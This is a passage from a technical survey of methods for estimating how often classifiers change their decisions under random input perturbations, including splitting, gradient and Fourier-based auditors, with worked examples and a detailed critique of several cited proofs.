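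Taking fewer steps requires less computation but leaves the copies too similar to the survivors they came from. On MNIST, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, needed more steps. On both datasets, the estimated rate fell smoothly as the radius shrank, and it agreed with plain sampling wherever flips were common enough to measure with five billion draws. A given rate occurred at a smaller radius on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The method also worked on a network with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

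Another experiment tracked an MNIST network during training meant to make it robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. At a radius of 0.1, the network was already mostly robust before this training began. At 0.2, the training helped. At 0.3, it helped at first, but flips became more common again after about 20 passes through the data. An auditor's conclusion about the training would therefore depend on which radius they tested.

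Splitting doesn't work if the classifier returns only labels. Every copy that keeps the label then has the same score, so there is no best tenth to select. The first level the procedure can set is a change of label, which makes the method plain sampling. Rounding probabilities to two decimals causes a milder form of the same problem, because many copies tie.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose using the network's weights to calculate a region that contains every violation, then importance sampling from that region. This helps if the region isn't much larger than the set of violations. They report no experiments. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for images because it works poorly when there are many inputs.

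### Learned scores and language models

For an image classifier, the difference between two outputs is an obvious score, but it is harder to measure how close a language model's answer is to breaking a safety rule. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the score from examples. They represent each input as a list of numbers taken from inside a neural network, compare it with known failures and known normal cases, and use the resulting measure of closeness as the score for splitting. They estimate that measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples with splitting and 10 million with plain sampling. The splitting figure assumes far fewer steps per copy than Webb and colleagues used.

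On 100 noisy MNIST images, the versions by Wang, Dong and colleagues came within about 0.00001, on average, of the rates from a million plain draws per image. A conventional splitting method, with settings from an earlier tool, reported an average rate of 0.0096 when the true figure was 0.0040. The researchers attribute this error to a badly chosen threshold, which counted copies as failures too early. Splitting can therefore give a wrong rate with no sign of error, and only the comparison with plain draws revealed it here. Their own method also depended on plain draws, because it learned from the failures found in the same million perturbations per image. An auditor who has found no failures therefore cannot train the score.

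The researchers then estimated how often a language model would give unsafe answers if a small fraction of users were trying to get them. This is the probability of a violation in a population of conversations, not the probability that perturbing an input changes its label. With attackers making up between 0.1% and 10% of users, the best version of their method had an average error of 2.6% relative to the reference figures, although those figures were uncertain by about 28% either way.

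The test is easier than the low overall rate suggests. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the overall rate was low only because the researchers multiplied this success rate by the small share of attackers. An auditor who knows that share could estimate the success rate by sampling only attacks, then do the same multiplication. At a success rate of 5%, about 1,900 attacks would give a relative error of 10%. Splitting would be more useful for attacks that almost never succeed.

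The method also guarantees with 95% confidence that, no matter when the user stops it, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This guarantee is weak because it limits false alarms but does not give the upper limit on the true risk that someone deciding whether to release a model would want.

*SCARCE* reviews other methods that researchers have tried for reaching rare outputs of language models. One is importance sampling over prompts. Another fits a curve to the riskiest queries in a sample and extrapolates to the much larger number of queries a deployed model receives.

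### Replacing draws with gradients

For a linear classifier an auditor could skip sampling altogether and calculate the rate from the weights, as in the table for 784 pixels. Han and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks. Their first estimator measures the network's outputs and gradients at the image, where a gradient states how fast an output changes with each pixel. It then treats the network as if it were linear with those slopes. With Gaussian noise of size σ per pixel, the distance to the boundary with another label is

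g/(σ‖∇g‖),

where g is the lead of the original label over the other one and ‖∇g‖ is the length of its gradient. With two labels, the normal curve converts this distance directly into a rate. With ten labels there are nine boundaries, and adding up nine separate probabilities would count some noisy copies twice. Han and colleagues avoid this with a nine-dimensional normal distribution that takes the angles between the boundaries into account.

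The second estimator averages outputs and gradients over a few noisy copies before applying the formula, so that the straight-line approximation suits the whole neighbourhood better. Five copies were enough. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, 10,000 plain draws per image took an hour and 41 minutes on an ordinary processor, the first estimator took 8 seconds and the second took 41. (The paper's text gives smaller speed-ups, of 35 and 17 times, which don't match these timings.)

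Both estimators require gradients, which auditors with black-box access don't get. An auditor could approximate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which would take 785 queries for an MNIST image, but only if the system returns precise scores rather than just labels.

Unlike sampling error, the gradient estimators' error is a bias, and it depends on how much the boundary curves within the range of the noise. For a simple curved boundary, Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error that grows with σ. Consistent with this, the estimators in their experiments were most accurate at small noise levels, where sampling is least accurate. They stayed accurate over a wider range of noise levels for networks trained to be robust, which tend to be closer to linear.

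But their accuracy for very rare flips remains untested, because the reference values came from 10,000 draws, which cannot measure a rate below about 1 in 10,000. When flips are rare, a small error in the distance to the boundary also has a large relative effect on the estimate. In the 784-pixel example, if the approximation placed the boundary 10% too far away, the estimate would be half the true rate at 20r* and one thirteenth of it at 10r*. The absolute error would still be far smaller at 10r* than at 20r*.

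### Fitting a distribution to confidence scores

RoMA, the method of Levy and Katz, uses the confidence scores that most classifiers can report alongside the label. It needs no weights or gradients. The procedure is:

1. Draw about 1,000 noisy copies of the image.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any label other than the original one.
3. Test whether these values follow a normal curve. If they don't, apply a power transformation, which stretches or squeezes the scale, and test again.
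4. If the second test also fails, stop without an answer.
5. Otherwise, calculate from the fitted curve how often the value would exceed a threshold such as 60%.

Step 5 counts only confident mistakes, so the result isn't a disagreement rate. Levy and Katz argue that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when confidence is low. The two rates can differ greatly. In one of their examples, the confidence in a wrong label has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The curve with these values puts about 4% of copies above the 60% threshold, but almost half above 50%, where the label has certainly changed.

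The normal curve is a strong assumption. Before transformation, the values passed the normality test for only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With the transformation, and noise of up to 0.04 per pixel, the method gave an answer for about 90% of images. It failed more often at small and large radii. Levy and Katz suspect that at small radii the scores are all nearly the same, which leaves little variation for the curve to fit. Averages over the test set exclude the failed images, which may differ from the rest.

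Passing the test also can't confirm that the curve is right five standard deviations above the mean, because a sample of 1,000 contains hardly any values more than three above it. The method is quick and informative for moderately rare mistakes. It processed all 10,000 images in 37 minutes and found that confident mistakes were almost five times as common for cats (2.9%) as for trucks (0.6%).

| Method | What the auditor must receive | What has to hold | Cost per image in the tests |
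|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Labels | Flips are common enough to count | 10,000 queries or more |
| Multi-level splitting | A precise numerical score | Small steps towards higher scores lead to the flips | Up to 10 million queries per level |
| Gradient estimators | Scores and gradients | The boundary is nearly flat within the range of the noise | Scores and gradients at 1 to 5 points |
| RoMA | Confidence scores | The scores follow a normal curve far into the tail, if necessary after a transformation | 1,000 queries |

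### Robustness curves

A result at one radius is a poor guide to the error at another, so some researchers report how error changes across a range of radii. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, call a plot of error against noise size a robustness curve. They raised the noise in 100 steps, from zero to one standard deviation of each feature. For classifiers, they measured error by the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer and runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a confident mistake. The curve's height at each noise size is a limit that the score stays under in 95% of noisy runs, divided by the score without noise.

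To describe the curves, they fitted a formula often used for growth processes, the Gompertz function:

y = L + (U − L) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here L and U are the lowest and highest levels, b sets the steepness and c is the noise level at which the curve rises fastest. On MNIST, error doubled at σ = 0.15 when every pixel received noise. The curve bent sharply upwards at about 0.19 and was steepest at 0.40. When each pixel had a one-in-four chance of receiving noise, error doubled at σ = 0.46.

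The 784-pixel linear classifier has a curve of the same general shape. Its disagreement rate is almost zero up to about 10r*, rises fastest near 34r*, and then levels off towards one half. With balanced binary features, the rate instead rises fastest at the smallest radii. An auditor used to one kind of data could easily choose the wrong radii for the other.

A robustness curve for the Brier score can't replace the disagreement rate. The score gets worse when noise lowers the network's confidence in a correct label, even if no label changes, and it requires probabilities and true labels. The overall ranking that Levene and Harris calculate is also hard to interpret, because it compares the shapes of the curves and ignores their heights. It places a network that predicts cancer deaths first of five and the MNIST network last, although the cancer network's squared error had already doubled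 at σ = 0.055.

The fitted formula is least reliable at small noise levels. For MNIST with noise on every pixel, it explains 99.9% of the variation in the curve but gives a relative error of 0.63 at zero noise, where the correct value is 1 by definition. The large errors at high noise dominate the fit, so a mismatch near zero barely affects its quality. Extending a fitted curve down to radii where flips are too rare to observe would be even riskier. An auditor who receives only labels can plot the disagreement rate directly, but can only put an upper limit on it at radii where no flips are observed.

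## Monotone classifiers: a faster method and a limit on every method

Multi-level splitting and the gradient estimators beat random pairs because they use more than the label. An auditor who receives only labels can still use earlier answers to choose which record to query next. For an arbitrary classifier, this improves how the number of queries depends on the disagreement rate by at most a constant factor. For a monotone classifier, the improvement can in theory be much larger, provided the perturbation is very small.

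A classifier is monotone if adding a favourable feature never turns an approval into a refusal. The lender's two-feature rule and the majority vote are monotone, as is any points system in which every favourable feature adds points. The parity classifier is not monotone, because one more "yes" can reverse an approval. If a feature such as a past default counts against applicants, the auditor can recode it as its opposite. Theorists call a classifier unate if such recoding makes it monotone. The results below assume balanced, independent binary features.

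### The limit for arbitrary classifiers

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove their limit with two families of random classifiers. For a small number α₀, classifiers in the first family approve a share 10α₀ of all possible records, and those in the second approve 600α₀. In both, the approved records are chosen at random. A perturbed copy that differs from its original is then no more likely to share the original's label than any other record is, so the disagreement rate is close to 2α(1 − α) times the chance that the copy differs, where α is the share approved. For any δ from 1/n to 1/2, the rate is at most 30α₀ in the first family and at least 60α₀ in the second, with 99% probability. An auditor who could estimate rates to within 30% could therefore tell which family a classifier came from.

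A few queries aren't enough for that. If α₀ is one in a million, the first family approves one record in 100,000 and the second approves 60 in 100,000. The probability that the auditor sees only refusals in 100 queries is 99.9% for the first family and 94% for the second. Choosing the records cleverly doesn't help, because every record not yet queried is equally likely to be approved. The auditor needs a number of queries proportional to 1/α₀, and so to 1/D. The number of random pairs needed is also proportional to 1/D, so no method can improve on random pairs by more than a constant factor.

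This argument holds the relative accuracy fixed. The rates in the two families differ by at least a factor of two, so the proof doesn't show how fast the auditor's work must grow as the target error ε shrinks.

### Why halving the error takes four times the queries

Suppose an auditor checks the fairness of a classifier with respect to one protected feature, race, by reversing the race field in every file and changing nothing else. Write z for the other fields, and let g(z) be 1 if changing race would change the decision and 0 otherwise. The disagreement rate is the average of g.

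The software could refuse everyone of one race and approve people of the other race exactly when g(z) = 1, where g can be any yes-or-no function. Each query then reveals at most one value of g, so estimating the disagreement rate is as hard as estimating the average of g.

Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, prove that estimating a function's average takes at least on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/η) queries, where ε is the absolute error and η the failure probability. The limit holds even if each query depends on earlier answers. Their proof compares random functions whose average is ½ + ε with random functions whose average is ½ − ε. After t queries, the expected number of "yes" answers differs by 2εt between the two cases, while chance moves the count by about √t/2. The difference is larger than the chance variation only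 when t is at least on the order of 1/ε².

For methods that make a fixed number of queries, their bound is explicit:

t ≥ ln(1/(38.5η))/(4ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, every method needs at least 8,100 queries, provided there are enough features. This lower bound is uninformative when η exceeds 2.6%, because its logarithm is then negative. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the same accuracy with 38,000 random pairs, or 76,000 queries, so a better method could reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of about nine. Goldreich surveys more refined sampling methods in *A Sample of Samplers*. They mainly reduce the number of random bits needed, and the number of queries stays on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/η).

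When D is near ½, an absolute error of ε is a relative error of about 2ε, so the 1/ε² growth applies to both kinds of error. When D is small, distinguishing an average of D(1 + ε) from one of D(1 − ε) requires t to grow as 1/(Dε²), because the expected counts differ by 2Dεt and the random variation in each count is about √(Dt).

The limit also applies when the perturbation flips each feature with probability δ. Suppose two random classifiers approve shares of ¼ + ε and ¼ − ε of inputs, and most perturbed copies differ from their originals. The rates at which the two classifiers decide differently on an input and its copy are then about 2ε apart. Telling the classifiers apart still takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, more than the roughly 1/ε that Ajarra and colleagues claim for robustness and individual fairness.

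A quantum computer could use fewer queries. Nayak and Wu show in *The quantum query complexity of approximating the median and related statistics* that on the order of 1/ε quantum queries are enough to estimate the average of a yes-or-no function, and that no quantum method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But a quantum query runs the classifier on a superposition of many records, and an auditor who submits ordinary files to a lender's system can't do that.

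### Testing many steps with two queries

The faster method for monotone classifiers relies on the fact that when favourable features are removed from an approved record one at a time, the label can change to a refusal but can never change back. Querying only the two ends of a ten-step path of such removals therefore shows whether any of the ten steps changed the decision. Testing a pair of records that differ in one feature also takes two queries but covers only one step. The method fails for the parity classifier because the label would change at all ten steps and the two ends would agree.

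Ordinary noise doesn't follow such a path. It removes some favourable features and adds others, so two changes of label can cancel. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan solve this by putting the same changes in a different order:

1. Draw a record x at random.
2. Remove each favourable feature that x has with probability δ. Call the result y.
3. Add each favourable feature that x lacked with probability δ. Call the result z.

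The record z has exactly the distribution of an ordinary perturbed copy. Since x and z are interchangeable, approvals turn into refusals as often as the reverse, so D is twice the probability that the classifier approves x and refuses z. If it refuses z, it must also refuse y, which has no favourable feature that z lacks. Therefore

D = 2 × p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the probability that the classifier approves x and refuses y, and p_B is the probability that it then refuses z as well.

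In the three-feature majority vote at δ = 0.1, for example, one record in eight has all three features, and step 2 turns its approval into a refusal with probability 0.028. Three in eight have exactly two features, and for them the probability is 0.19. So p_A = (0.028 + 3 × 0.19)/8 ≈ 0.0748. Step 3 restores the approval in about 9% of these cases, so p_B is about 0.91. Then D = 2 × p_A × p_B ≈ 0.136, which matches the value given by the polynomial for the majority vote.

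The method estimates p_A and p_B separately. For small δ, p_A is close to δI/2 (0.075 in the example), where I is the total influence. To estimate I, the auditor walks down from random records and queries both ends of each walk. A walk of w steps includes a decision-changing step with probability about wI/n, w times the chance for a single step. This part comes from an earlier algorithm by Ron, Rubinfeld and colleagues.

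To estimate p_B, the auditor needs cases in which removing features has turned an approval into a refusal. These are rare when δ is small, so the method constructs them:

1. Walk down from a random record and query both ends. If the labels agree, start again.
2. If they differ, query the midpoint and keep the half whose ends have different labels. Repeat until a single decision-changing step remains. On a 64-step walk this takes six queries.
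3. Extend the path up and down from that step to get x and y, choosing the lengths as noise would. Long noise paths are more likely to cross any given step, so the lengths must favour long paths.
4. Add features to y as noise would, and query the resulting z.

The auditor estimates p_B as the share of cases in which the classifier refuses z. Step 3 uses no queries, since the auditor can simulate the noise without the classifier.

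The walks can't be too long, because the method must find every decision-changing step with nearly equal probability. A random record has about n/2 favourable features, give or take √n/2, and records with many more or many fewer are rare. Over a long walk, the number of records with the same count of favourable features would change greatly, so the method would find some steps more often than others. Walks shorter than about √(n/log n) steps avoid this. The noise removes δn/2 favourable features on average, so its descending path is short enough only if δ is below roughly 1/√n.

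### The gain disappears as δ grows

For δ between 1/n and 1/(√n log n), Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show that the method reaches a relative error of ε, with probability at least 2/3, at an expected cost on the order of

√n × δ × log^1.5(n)/(Dε³)

queries. The auditor also needs a rough lower limit on D in advance. Random pairs cost on the order of 1/(Dε²), so the ratio of the two costs is

√n × δ × log^1.5(n)/ε.

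At δ = 1/n the ratio is log^1.5(n)/(√n × ε), which is the reported √n gain at a fixed ε, apart from the logarithmic factor. The ratio then grows in proportion to δ. For small δ, D is proportional to δ, so δ cancels from the amount of work the path method needs, while random pairs need less work as δ grows.

At the upper end of the range the ratio is √(log n)/ε, so random pairs are already cheaper. The conference version of the paper ends the range slightly earlier, at 1/(√n log^1.5 n), where the ratio is 1/ε. Even at δ = 1/n, the path method wins only if the auditor accepts a large enough relative error. With natural logarithms and all constant factors ignored, the figures are:

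| Features | Range of δ | Average number of features changed | Relative error above which the path method is cheaper, at δ = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 to 0.075 | 1 to 1.5 | 116% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0011 | 1 to 11 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 to 0.000072 | 1 to 72 | 5% |

With a million features and a relative error of 10%, the path method halves the computation at δ = 1/n. It loses this advantage once δ reaches 2/n.

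The constants in the proof make the method far slower. To estimate p_B, it waits for 768 ln(200)/ε² refusals of z, which is about 407,000 for a relative error of 10%. Random pairs reach a relative standard error of 10% after about 100 disagreements. The proof also limits the walks to ε/12,400 × √(n/log n) steps. With ε = 0.1, that limit is below one step unless the classifier has more than 400 billion features. A tuned version could use longer walks, but the guarantee wouldn't cover it, and Rubinfeld and Vasilyan report no experiments.

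The idea looks more practical when δ is well below 1/n. D is then close to δI, so the auditor can skip p_B and multiply an estimate of the total influence I by δ. At δ = 1/(10n), δI overstates D by at most about 10%. A later version of the algorithm by Ron, Rubinfeld and colleagues estimates I with on the order of √n/(Iε²) queries, while flipping one random feature at a time takes n/(Iε²). This saves a factor of √n without the extra logarithms or the extra factor of 1/ε.

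The guarantees don't cover skewed features, because typical records then no longer have about half of the favourable features. One-hot codes cause a different problem, because a walk that removes one column at a time soon produces records with no category.

### The limit for monotone classifiers

Monotonicity makes some questions easy to answer. To check whether a monotone classifier refuses everyone, an auditor only has to query the record with every favourable feature. An arbitrary classifier might approve just one of the 2ⁿ records, and it could be any of them. Monotonicity doesn't make the disagreement rate this easy to estimate.

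Rubinfeld and Vasilyan again compare two kinds of classifier. The first approves only applicants with an unusually large number of favourable features. The second approves those applicants and anyone who satisfies every item on at least one of a huge number of random checklists, each about √n items long. Both approve the record with every favourable feature, so querying it doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the auditor must find an applicant below the cut-off who satisfies a checklist. Such applicants are rare even just below the cut-off, where they are most common.

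Every method therefore needs at least about min(1, δ√n)/D queries to estimate D within a constant factor. When δ is above 1/√n, this bound is 1/D, so random pairs are nearly optimal even if the auditor knows that the classifier is monotone. They may still need more queries than the best method, by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. With a million features this factor can be about 40, so the theorem does not rule out a noticeably faster method.

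Monotonicity doesn't much reduce the number of queries needed for a fairness audit of one protected feature either. The software that refuses everyone of one race and approves people of the other when g(z) = 1 is monotone whenever g is, and its disagreement rate is the share of records for which g(z) = 1. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that estimating such a share takes nearly 1/D queries, even for a monotone g. Monotonicity does make the audit's result easier to interpret, because changing the race field from one value to the other can change decisions in only one direction. The disagreement rate therefore equals the gap in approval rates between the two versions of the files.

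### Checking that a classifier is monotone

An auditor who can't see inside the software may have to test whether it is monotone. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that telling monotone functions of n features from functions far from monotone takes almost √n queries, however the tester chooses them. The best known test uses about √n, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 features that is on the order of 100 queries, fewer than most audits use.

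The path method can fail even on a classifier that passes the test. A function is "far from monotone" if it differs from every monotone function on at least a fixed share of inputs, and a smaller share can account for all of a low disagreement rate. Suppose the software approves one record in 2,000, scattered at random. It differs from the monotone rule "refuse everyone" on only 0.05% of records, so it would probably pass a test with a tolerance of 1%. Its disagreement rate at δ = 1/n is about 0.06%, all from those scattered approvals. A ten-step walk would end in a different label about as often as a one-step walk, so an auditor using ten-step walks would underestimate the total influence by a factor of about ten.

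## The Active Fourier Auditor: estimating without perturbed copies

The path method works only for monotone classifiers. The Active Fourier Auditor, which Ajarra and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, makes no such assumption. It doesn't count pairs with different labels. Instead, it estimates the classifier's largest Fourier coefficients and calculates the result from them:

1. Find every set S of features whose coefficient ĥ(S) is at least a threshold τ in absolute value.
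2. Square each of these coefficients.
3. Multiply each square by ρ^|S|, where ρ = 1 − 2δ and |S| is the number of features in S.
4. Add up the results.

The three-feature majority vote has a coefficient of ½ for each single feature and −½ for the product of all three. At δ = 0.25, ρ is 0.5 and the sum is ¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.125 = 0.406.

This sum is the noise stability, which Ajarra and colleagues mistake for the disagreement rate. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, gives the correct conversion:

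D = ½(1 − Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)²).

For the majority vote, this gives 0.297, which matches the rate found by direct counting. Without the conversion, the result moves in the wrong direction as the noise changes. At δ = 0.01, the method would give 0.97 for a vote whose label changes 1.5% of the time. The figures below use the correct conversion, which also halves any error in the stability estimate.

The attraction of the method is that one list of coefficients answers many questions. The auditor can calculate the disagreement rate at every flip probability without further queries. The same list serves a fairness audit in which only some features may flip. For the majority vote, it shows that reversing the first feature alone changes the label at a rate of ¼ + ¼ = ½, because two of the four sets contain that feature. (In defining individual fairness, Ajarra and colleagues give the flip probability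 as (1 + ρ)/2, but their formula requires (1 − ρ)/2. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2023), in *Active Fourier Verifier*, a set of slides on an earlier version, use the second expression throughout.)

### Searching for large coefficients

A classifier with 20 binary features has more than a million coefficients. To find the large ones, Ajarra and colleagues use the Goldreich–Levin search, which two cryptographers published in 1989 and others soon adapted to machine learning. It sorts the sets of features into buckets. A bucket holds all sets that agree on the first few features, such as every set that contains feature 1 but not feature 2. The weight of a bucket is the sum of the squared coefficients of its sets. O'Donnell describes the search as follows:

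1. Start with a single bucket that holds all 2ⁿ sets. Its weight is 1.
2. Take the next feature and split each bucket in two, one half with the sets that contain the feature and the other with the sets that don't.
3. Estimate the weight of each new bucket to within τ²/4.
4. Discard every bucket whose estimated weight is τ²/2 or less.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no features remain. Each surviving bucket then holds one set.

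Ajarra and colleagues choose τ² = 4ε, estimate each weight to within ε, and discard buckets with estimates up to 2ε. A set with a coefficient of at least τ contributes at least 4ε to its bucket's weight, so the bucket's estimate is at least 3ε and the search keeps it. Every surviving bucket has a true weight of at least ε. Since the weights sum to 1, at most 1/ε buckets survive each round, and the search finishes after at most 2n/ε weight estimates.

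For the majority vote with ε = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.1:

| Split on | Buckets and their weights | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Sets with feature 1: ½; sets without it: ½ | None |
| Feature 2 | Four buckets of two sets: ¼ each | None |
| Feature 3 | {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}: ¼ each; the other four sets: 0 | The four with weight 0 |

The search estimates 14 weights to find four coefficients out of eight, so it saves no work here. It helps when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose the file has 17 more fields that don't affect the vote. Four buckets remain after each further split, and each split takes eight estimates, so the total is 14 + 17 × 8 = 150 estimates for a file with more than a million possible sets of fields.

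Even in this easy case, the threshold can make the search discard a bucket of weight ¼. At ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and the estimates may be off by 0.1, so the search could estimate the weight as 0.15.

### The search still queries related pairs

Estimating a bucket's weight takes pairs of inputs that share some features. Suppose the search has split on the first k features, and S is the set of those features that the bucket's sets contain. The auditor draws values z for the remaining features and two independent sets of values, u and u′, for the first k. The weight of the bucket is the average of

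h(u, z)χ_S(u) × h(u′, z)χ_S(u′),

where χ_S(u) is the product of the features in S, as before. To see why, hold z fixed and average h(u, z)χ_S(u) over u. Every term in the Fourier expansion cancels except those in the bucket, which leaves a smaller expansion in z alone. By Parseval's identity, the average square of that expansion is the sum of its squared coefficients. The auditor can't observe the square directly, but the product of two independent draws with the same z has the right average.

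The two inputs are therefore an original and a copy in which each of the first k features flips with probability ½ and the others stay the same. After the first split, the pair can differ only in feature 1. The weight of the bucket of sets that contain feature 1 then equals the rate at which flipping feature 1 changes the label, so the search begins with an ordinary fairness test of one feature. The pairs become less alike as the search continues, and in the last round the two inputs are independent.

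Ajarra and colleagues write that their method estimates large coefficients "without perturbing the input features". The final sum doesn't perturb them, but the search that provides the list of coefficients does.

It also affects what access the auditor needs. Rubinfeld and Peng (2026) point out in lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that nobody knows how to find the large coefficients efficiently from random inputs alone, so the auditor has to choose the inputs. But Ajarra and colleagues describe an auditor who draws a batch of inputs from the population, collects the labels and passes them to the search. A batch of 1,000 random inputs with 20 features contains about half a million pairs. Only about 15 of these pairs agree on the last 15 features, and about one agrees on the last 19. The auditor must therefore construct most of the records, and some of them may describe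 people who cannot exist.

### Does the cost grow as 1/ε?

Ajarra and colleagues claim a query count of order 1/ε and call it optimal, but the lower bound for arbitrary classifiers rules it out. Their earlier slides gave a bound that grows at least as fast as 1/ε². The apparent improvement to 1/ε comes from an error in the later proof.

The proof starts with a sound estimate of the squared coefficient ĥ(S)². For a random input x, h(x)χ_S(x) is +1 or −1 and has mean ĥ(S). The auditor collects m₁ of these values and then another m₂, multiplies every value in the first batch by every value in the second, and averages the m₁m₂ products. Ajarra and colleagues then apply Hoeffding's inequality as though the products were independent. With two batches of 500, this treats 1,000 labels as 250,000 independent observations.

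The average of all the products is the average of the first batch times the average of the second. For a coefficient of 0.5, each value has a variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the average of 500 values has a standard error of √(0.75/500), or 0.039. The product of two such averages has a standard error of about 0.5 × √2 × 0.039 = 0.027. The estimate of the squared coefficient therefore misses the true value of 0.25 by 0.055 or more in about 4.5% of runs, which exceeds the proof's upper bound of 0.54%.

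The discrepancy grows with the sample size. With ten times as many queries, the error in the proof's bound falls by a factor of 10, but the standard error falls only by a factor of √10, to 0.0087. For two batches of 5,000, the bound still puts the chance of an error of at least 0.0055 at no more than 0.54%, while the true chance is about 53%.

The proof's rate is right for a coefficient of zero, because both batch averages are then close to zero and their product shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the sample size m grows. But the search discards those coefficients. For any coefficient it keeps, other than +1 or −1, the number of samples needed to estimate the square grows as 1/ε². *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* gives the same rate, (1/ε²) log(1/η), for estimating a single coefficient whose set the auditor already knows.

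The theorem's formula can also give a negative number of queries. It includes a factor of 1 − 4c, where c is the sum of ρ^|S| over all the sets that the search did not find. For the majority vote at δ = 0.25, those are the empty set, which contributes 1, and three pairs of features, which contribute 0.25 each, so c is 1.75 and the factor is −6. The factor is negative for every balanced classifier, because the empty set has a coefficient of zero and the search does not find it. That set adds 1 to c, which makes the factor −3 or lower.

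The negative factor reflects a real difficulty. The proof allows each omitted set a squared coefficient of up to τ², or 4ε, so together the omitted sets could add 4εc to the error. Once c exceeds ¼, this amount alone is larger than ε, and no number of queries can bring the guaranteed error down to ε. Even when the factor is positive, Ajarra and colleagues multiply by it where the algebra requires division, so their formula gives fewer queries when the omitted sets could add more error.

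The proof also divides the sample into its two batches by the protected feature, which can bias the estimate. For example, suppose income is the protected feature and the lender's rule approves applicants with both sufficient income and a clean history. The average of h(x)χ_S(x) for the income feature is 0 among applicants with sufficient income and 1 among the others. The product of these averages is 0, but the squared coefficient is ¼. Dividing the sample at random avoids this bias.

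Finally, the theorem doesn't count the search's queries. At ε = 0.05 with 20 features, the search may need up to 800 weight estimates. The auditor can reuse the same pairs for all buckets in a round, because only the products χ_S change. By Hoeffding's inequality, it still needs about 8,300 pairs per round for all the estimates to be accurate with 95% probability. At two queries per pair, that is about 332,000 queries over 20 rounds. Estimating the noise stability directly from random pairs, to within the same 0.05, takes about 5,900 queries. These are worst-case guarantees, and a practical search could use far fewer queries, but proving that it had found every large coefficient would require a different argument.

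### Many small coefficients

Suppose an auditor applies the method to a majority vote of 101 features. The largest coefficients belong to the single features and to the product of all 101. O'Donnell's exact formula gives their size as

(100 choose 50)/2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0796,

so their squares are about 0.0063. With ε = 0.01, the search discards any set with an estimated weight of 0.02 or less. It can misjudge a weight by at most 0.01, so it discards every set.

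The sum over an empty list is zero, so the method returns a stability of 0, which corresponds to a disagreement rate of ½. The true stability of a large majority vote is close to (2/π) arcsin ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the stability and the disagreement rate are both about 1/3. The method's error in the stability is therefore more than 30 times the requested ε. Sampling 18,444 random pairs is enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within 0.01 with 95% probability, however the classifier's Fourier coefficients are distributed.

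O'Donnell shows that any balanced points system has nearly the same stability as the majority vote of 101 features if no feature carries much of the total weight. A logistic regression that combines many weak predictors could easily be such a system.

Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. To be certain of finding the single features, the auditor would have to set ε to about 0.0016. The next largest group of coefficients belongs to sets of three features. There are 166,650 such sets, and together they account for about 11% of the total weight, but each one has a squared coefficient below one in a million. The table shows the disagreement rate that the method would report if it estimated every coefficient it found without error:

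| Flip probability δ | True rate | No sets found | Single features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.500 | 0.212 |
| 0.25 | 0.332 | 0.500 | 0.340 |
| 0.45 | 0.468 | 0.500 | 0.468 |

This truncation error falls as the flip probability rises, whereas the absolute sampling error with random pairs grows with δ up to ½. An omitted set adds ½ρ^|S|ĥ(S)² to the reported rate, and ρ^|S| shrinks with more noise, especially for large sets. Truncation therefore distorts the estimate most at small radii, where the true rate is low and even a moderate absolute error is relatively large. At δ = 0.05, the method overstates the rate by half even after finding all 101 single features.

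An auditor can detect the problem by adding up the squares that the search has found. Parseval's identity says that all of them sum to 1, so any shortfall w is the weight of the omitted sets. Apart from sampling error, the true disagreement rate then lies between

½ Σ (1 − ρ^|S|) ĥ(S)² and the same sum plus w/2,

where the sum runs over the sets found. For the 101-feature vote at δ = 0.05, the squares found add up to 0.646, and the rate lies between 0.035 and 0.212. The method reports the upper end of this range, because treating the omitted sets as zero amounts to assuming that they contribute as much disagreement as possible.

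An even simpler check works for monotone classifiers. O'Donnell notes that for these classifiers, the coefficient of a set is never larger in absolute value than that of any single feature in it. The auditor can therefore estimate the coefficients of the single features and the empty set from one random batch before starting the search. If all of them are below the threshold, the auditor can skip the search.

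The right threshold τ depends on the classifier as well as on ε. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* uses a threshold of ε/t for classifiers with most of their weight on t sets. Rubinfeld and Peng use ε divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. This works because the square of each omitted coefficient is less than τ times its absolute value, so the omitted squares add up to less than τ times that sum, which is ε. For a decision tree with 16 leaves, the sum is at most 16. With ε = 0.01, a threshold of about 0.0006 therefore keeps the omitted weight below ε, whereas Ajarra and colleagues' rule sets the threshold at 0.2. The lower threshold is cautious and would make the search take far more computation.

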